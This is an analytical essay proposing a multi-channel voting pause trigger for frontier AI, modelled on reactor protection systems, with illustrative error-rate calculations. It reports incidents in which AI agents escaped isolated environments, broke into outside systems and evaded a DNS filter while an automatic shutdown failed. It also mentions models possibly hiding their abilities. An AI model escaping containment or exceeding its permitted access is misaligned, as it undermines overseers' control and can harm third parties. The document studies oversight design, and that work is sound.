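Some published rules already combine measurements, but for purposes other than triggering a pause. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that new legal obligations apply to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This rule would determine which companies the law covers. Its indicators are easier to verify than the speed of research.

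*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes tentative proposals for US regulation. It defines pacing as controlling when developers may build AI above a specified level of capability. This limits how capable AI is, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast it improves. A capability trigger could fire even if progress were slow, and a speed trigger could fire while models were still fairly weak.

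OpenAI has come closer to a trigger with several indicators. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, calls for common measurements across developers. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. Developers would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests to judge whether a model had reached a threshold.

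Perplexity would be a useful addition because it does not depend on graded tasks, so a fault in a popular benchmark would not necessarily affect it. Developers would have to measure it on the same text, and that text would have to be absent from every model's training data, since a model trained on it would score better than it should. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts text rather than how well it does research. OpenAI has published how its own scores changed over time but has not set an exact threshold. Until someone does, neither perplexity nor the other tests can be used as votes in the trigger.

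## What voting and bypass would require in an AI trigger

No AI developer appears to have a pause trigger in which several independent measurements vote. The table lists eight practices from reactor protection and one possible way to follow each in such a trigger.

| Requirement | Reactor practice | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| One agreed variable and setpoint | Two votes count only if they concern the same variable | All developers use the same quantity, test material, calculation and limit |
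| Separate channels | Each variable has four transmitters, separate from the plant's controls | Four groups have their own data, methods, staff and funding |
| A missing report counts as a vote to pause | A channel that loses power votes to trip | A channel votes to pause if its report is late or incomplete |
| Tests with known inputs | Technicians feed a false signal to the bistable | Each group assesses disguised cases to which only the tester knows the answer |
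| A limit on channels out of service | Only one channel may be in bypass, for a limited time | One channel may be out, for a fixed number of weeks |
| A bypass key that the developer does not hold | The plant controls the keys under the regulator's rules | A public body approves and publishes every bypass |
| A tested means of stopping | Technicians test the trip breakers | The developer holds regular drills on real training runs |
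| A rule for restarting | The plant analyzes an unplanned shutdown before restarting | An outside body confirms that the developer has met written conditions |

### One variable and one setpoint

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has come closest to proposing a shared setpoint. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, which is lower when a model predicts better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would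 not cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI behavior.

The developers' losses are not yet comparable. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, points out that each company measures its loss on its own private code. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600. Their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63, so a setpoint of 0.70 would stop only one of the developers. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference. An outside body would have to choose a common test passage and keep it secret from the developers.

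Kaplan also warns that a limit on this loss alone would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which comes after the training stage that the loss measures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Reactor trip systems handle this kind of problem by monitoring several variables, and an AI trigger could similarly have one setpoint for loss and another for capability after all training. If the two sets of channels were independent, their false alarm rates would roughly add.

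Developers already have conditions for stopping. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before safeguards are ready, but each company writes its own. When OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

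### Separate data, methods, staff and paymasters

The four channels could be the developer, a government institute and two outside research groups. Each would estimate the same quantity with its own test questions and analysts, and none would see another's result before voting. A common fund could pay the outside groups, so that no developer could end the contract of a group whose readings it disliked.

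Reactors don't have this last kind of separation, since one company owns all four channels and employs the technicians who calibrate them. But that company has little to gain from a transmitter that reads low, because it could lose the plant if the core were damaged. An AI developer that avoids a pause may gain a lead over its competitors, while much of the harm from a missed warning could fall on other people.

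Separate groups would still depend on the developer for access to its unreleased models. If the developer withheld its strongest model, all four channels could read low together. Kaplan supports placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which would make withholding a model harder. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. A pause trigger would need these evaluations while the models are still in training, as well as access to records that developers now keep to themselves. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI answered questions from members of Congress about its security incidents but did not send the logs.

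### Missing reports and known inputs

Under the de-energize-to-trip principle, a developer could not avoid a pause by withholding data. Each channel would have a reporting deadline, and a report still missing after it would count as a vote to pause. One missing report would leave a one-out-of-three system, and two would cause a pause immediately. Any two groups could stop development by failing to do their work, so the rule would have to bind them as well as the developer.

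US states have started to set deadlines for related reports. According to CPO Magazine, an Illinois bill requires developers to report critical safety failures within 72 hours and to get an outside security audit every year. An annual audit would happen too rarely to serve as a channel for a quantity that can change greatly within months.

An outside examiner could test a channel by taking the records of past models, removing the names and dates, and altering some scores so that progress crosses the limit. If the group reviewing these records did not vote to pause, it would have a hidden fault. Like the test of a bistable, this checks the analysis but not the source of the data. A more complete test could give the group a model that a separate team had trained to do badly on purpose, and check whether the group noticed.

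Examiners can only simulate problems they have thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The known inputs used to test an AI trigger would need similar additions after every unexpected failure.

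### An illustrative calculation

Nobody has measured the error rates of such channels, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose each of four independent channels misses 20 percent of real crossings of the limit and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when the limit has not been reached. The short formulas used for reactors are less accurate with errors this large, so the calculation adds up every combination.

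With two-out-of-four voting, the trigger misses a crossing if three or four channels miss it:

4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴ = 0.0256 + 0.0016 = 2.7 percent

It pauses development falsely if at least two channels give false alarms:

6 × 0.05² × 0.95² + 4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ = 1.4 percent

Now suppose one channel is in bypass while examiners revalidate it, meaning they check that it still works. The other three form a two-out-of-three system:

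Missed: 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4 percent

False: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7 percent

If the channel counts as tripped instead, any one of the other three can cause a pause:

Missed: 0.2³ = 0.8 percent

False: 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3 percent

To include shared causes, suppose that 30 percent of each channel's misses come from a cause that affects all the channels. That cause blocks the trigger in 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent, of crossings. In the other 94 percent, each channel misses independently with a probability of 0.14:

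Four channels: 0.06 + 0.94 × (4 × 0.14³ × 0.86 + 0.14⁴) = 6.9 percent

One bypassed: 0.06 + 0.94 × (3 × 0.14² × 0.86 + 0.14³) = 11.0 percent

This version is slightly generous, since each channel then misses 19.2 percent of crossings in total instead of 20.

| State of the channels | Missed, independent channels | Missed, with shared causes | False pause, independent channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 20% | 19.2% | 5% |
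| Four channels | 2.7% | 6.9% | 1.4% |
| One bypassed | 10.4% | 11.0% | 0.7% |
| One tripped | 0.8% | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| Two bypassed | 36% | 30.5% | 0.25% |
| One bypassed, one tripped | 4% | 7.8% | 9.8% |

Requiring three votes out of four would reduce false pauses to 0.05 percent, but even with independent channels, the trigger would miss 18.1 percent of crossings, only slightly fewer than one channel alone.

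The false pause figures apply to each round of reports. With quarterly reports, 1.4 percent means about one false pause every 18 years. With weekly reports, it would mean about three every four years if the errors in one week were unrelated to those in the next. But a faulty benchmark would probably stay faulty, so more frequent reports would add fewer false pauses than this, and fewer new chances to catch a crossing that the channels had already missed.

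### Limits on bypass

With two channels bypassed, the trigger misses more than a third of crossings in the independent case, which makes it worse than a single channel. Only one channel should therefore be bypassed at a time, as in a reactor. If a second channel drops out, it should count as tripped.

The time limit on bypass matters too. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to produce one estimate. If revalidating each of four channels took that long every year, one channel or another would be in bypass for 44 weeks out of 52, and the trigger would miss 9.2 percent of crossings on average. The NRC objected to the Babcock and Wilcox plants for the same reason: the trigger would be a three-channel system for most of the year. Limiting bypass to two weeks per channel would reduce the average miss rate to 3.9 percent.

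Bypassing the channel is also harder to justify here than in a reactor. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that progress has crossed the limit when the channels report. Counting the channel as tripped then adds about 13 false pauses for each missed crossing it prevents, or about 26 with the shared causes above. The equivalent figures for one variable in a reactor were about four million and 130,000. The ratio is much lower for AI because weak channels miss so many crossings that the extra vote is often needed to trigger a pause. Counting the channel as tripped is therefore the better option for anyone who thinks a missed crossing is more than 26 times as bad as a false pause. But a 14.3 percent chance of a false pause in every round would be hard to accept for long, so this option needs a time limit too.

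Reactor operators hold their own bypass keys, although the regulator decides how they may use them. An AI trigger would need a stricter rule because the trigger restrains the developer. The developer could ask for a bypass, but a public body would have to approve it, publish the reason and set its end date.

### What set off OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show how a developer decides to stop without such a system. In July, during a test of hacking ability, its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. On August 7 it determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have a critical level of hacking ability.

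OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these two developments and rapid progress in internal research as the background to the pause the company announced on August 18. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run remained on hold after that.

The evidence about Astra resembles a reading close to a setpoint. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level must have sufficient safeguards even while it is still in development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. This is a chain of command, with no independent channel that can force a stop. The breach and the evidence about Astra concerned different variables,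 so they would not have counted as two votes under the coincidence rule. It was still reasonable for OpenAI to consider them together, as an engineer might have done with the two readings from the steam leak.

The September pause followed a single event on September 20, when an agent in a training run found a gap in the filter for the domain name system, which matches website names to network addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, not the live internet. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

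OpenAI had announced a rule in August for alerts about serious security violations. Staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If the rule covered this alert, staff should have stopped the run about two hours earlier. As at Salem, the measurement worked but the equipment that should have acted on it did not.

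IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's incident report, which explains that OpenAI's safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the affected run and, in a separate decision, "subsequently" paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of those models with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) puts the decision on September 25. The wider pause may therefore have lasted about six days instead of eleven.

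OpenAI made both decisions itself, without anything like a vote among independent measurements. The decisions resemble an operator's manual trip more than an automatic one.

The monitoring system doesn't vote either. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators, which use much more computing power. This reduces false alarms, but the investigators can't catch problems the detectors don't pass on. If each of two such stages independently missed 20 percent of problems, the pair would miss 36 percent, as in two-out-of-two voting. The investigators also examine the model's written reasoning, which, as Fortune notes, does not always reflect its real goals.

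The 30-minute rule is closer to reactor practice because doubt leads to a pause. However, OpenAI's staff decide whether an alert is false, so the developer in effect controls the bypass.

### A tested means of stopping

OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central system for stopping the company's research models. It says the system connects to every research job that generates model output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how a job is stopped. The monitoring system sends the job's ID number to Control Room. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored permissions that have not yet expired, and OpenAI is trying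 to eliminate it.

Two features match reactor practice. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from these jobs until the service returns, much as a reactor trips when its protection system loses power. The halt also doesn't depend on researchers building a stop function into their programs, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese report on the November document.

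A faster halt would have helped in September only if someone, or an automatic rule, had ordered it promptly. The agent's contact with the chatbot lasted up to 2 hours and 48 minutes. If the halt had been ordered at the moment of the alert and the Control Room had been working, the contact would have lasted about 16 minutes, nearly all of it before the alert. The 35 seconds do not include the time to detect a problem or decide what to do.

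A development pause would also need more than Control Room. Control Room blocks model output, which reinforcement learning requires. In pretraining, the earlier stage that perplexity measures, a model learns to predict existing text and mostly does not need to generate any. A trigger with a limit on perplexity would therefore need another way to stop training. Even for reinforcement learning, every halt order passes through one central system, much as every automatic trip in a Combustion Engineering plant passes through the same four relays. The models stop if Control Room goes down, but a fault that left it running and granting every request would be more dangerous. Giving the data center's operator a separate way to cut off the computers would protect against that.

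Drills could show whether either method works. Someone outside the research team would, without warning, order a halt to a real run and record how long the model kept producing output.

A government might also want its own way to order a stop. The Next Web reported in early September that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill then in committee, would let the US homeland security secretary order a model shut down after certain incidents. CPO Magazine reports that developers who failed to comply could be fined up to $20 million a day. The developer's equipment would still have to carry out the order.

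### A rule for restarting

After Salem, the NRC required plants to analyze unplanned shutdowns before restarting. OpenAI also investigated before resuming work. To end the September pause, it required proof that it had closed the gap and further attempts to break through the new controls. It added blocks in two independent layers. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to October 1. OpenAI planned a new run with better alignment instead of resuming training of the model that had escaped.

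These are sensible conditions, but OpenAI wrote them after the incident and judged for itself whether it had met them. Condon quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident" of having additional safeguards. A preset rule would specify the evidence needed and require an outside body to check it. It could also let work resume in stages. After the July breach, OpenAI reviewed its research jobs one by one and prioritized safety work when moving jobs to more secure systems.

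After a trip, a reactor's power falls quickly, and operators can bring the plant back to normal conditions. But a model's loss and capabilities stay the same during a pause, so a developer that had to wait for the reading to return below the setpoint could never restart. Pachocki's proposal avoids this by tying the end of a pause to progress in monitoring, after which developers would agree on a new limit. A trigger based on the speed of progress has the opposite problem, because the measured speed falls when work stops, which would permit a restart even if nobody had made anything safer.

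### How far the reactor comparison holds

Engineers can estimate the pressure at which the lid of a reactor vessel would lift, and set the trip well below it. Nobody knows the loss or speed of progress at which AI development becomes dangerous, or whether any single value marks that point. So a trigger could work as designed and still stop development far too early or too late.

Voting does not solve this problem, but it can make developers more likely to notice when they reach an agreed limit. That may be worthwhile even if the limit is partly arbitrary, and society enforces many such limits, including speed limits. But supporters should not claim that danger begins at the setpoint or that staying within it proves safety.

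A second objection is that reactor engineers had tested bistables more than 15,000 times, whereas an AI trigger would begin with almost no test record. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability. A channel that worked for one generation of models might therefore fail for the next.

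Demonstrating the modest performance assumed in the example would take far fewer tests than the 400,000 or so simulated upsets needed for shared reactor software. If a channel caught 14 staged crossings in a row, an examiner could be 95 percent confident that it missed no more than 20 percent of crossings like those. If at least one of the four channels caught the crossing in each of 49 trials, the examiner could rule out, with the same confidence, a shared cause that made all four miss 6 percent of such crossings. The hard part is making the staged crossings realistic, especially if a real one might involve a developer hiding a model or a model hiding its abilities. Examiners would also have to repeat the tests for each new generation.

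Restarting a reactor is also easier than undoing the effects of a false pause. A developer that pauses alone may lose its lead, and OpenAI's leaders described the September pause as having "a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief. A developer would lose less ground if all the leading developers shared one trigger and stopped together, though a single false alarm would then stop all of them. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop important work for a week or two and resume it, but they are little evidence about a pause that lasts many months or that an outside body imposes.

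Redundancy can be worthwhile even when the instruments are poor, so four poor measurements of AI progress can be much better than one if they are independent. In the example, one channel misses 200 of 1,000 real crossings, while four channels with two votes required miss 27, so redundancy catches 173 more. A single reactor bistable misses only about 0.5 of 1,000 real demands, so redundancy can catch at most that many more. Redundancy reduces the reactor's missed trips by a factor of a million and the AI trigger's missed crossings by a factor of only about seven, but the number of additional warnings matters more than the proportion to someone deciding whether to build the trigger.

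Adding a fourth channel also retains more of its benefit under shared causes of failure when the channels are weak. With 30 percent of misses shared, the fourth channel still reduces missed crossings from 11.0 percent to 6.9 percent, a 37 percent reduction. In the earlier reactor example with a beta factor of 10 percent, it reduced missed trips by only about 1 percent because independent failures were already rare. Adding more channels could not bring the AI trigger's misses below 6 percent unless the designers removed the shared cause.

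Two-out-of-four voting reduces false pauses only if each channel gives a false alarm less than about 23 percent of the time. Above that rate, two false votes occur together so often that the four channels would cause more false pauses than one channel alone.
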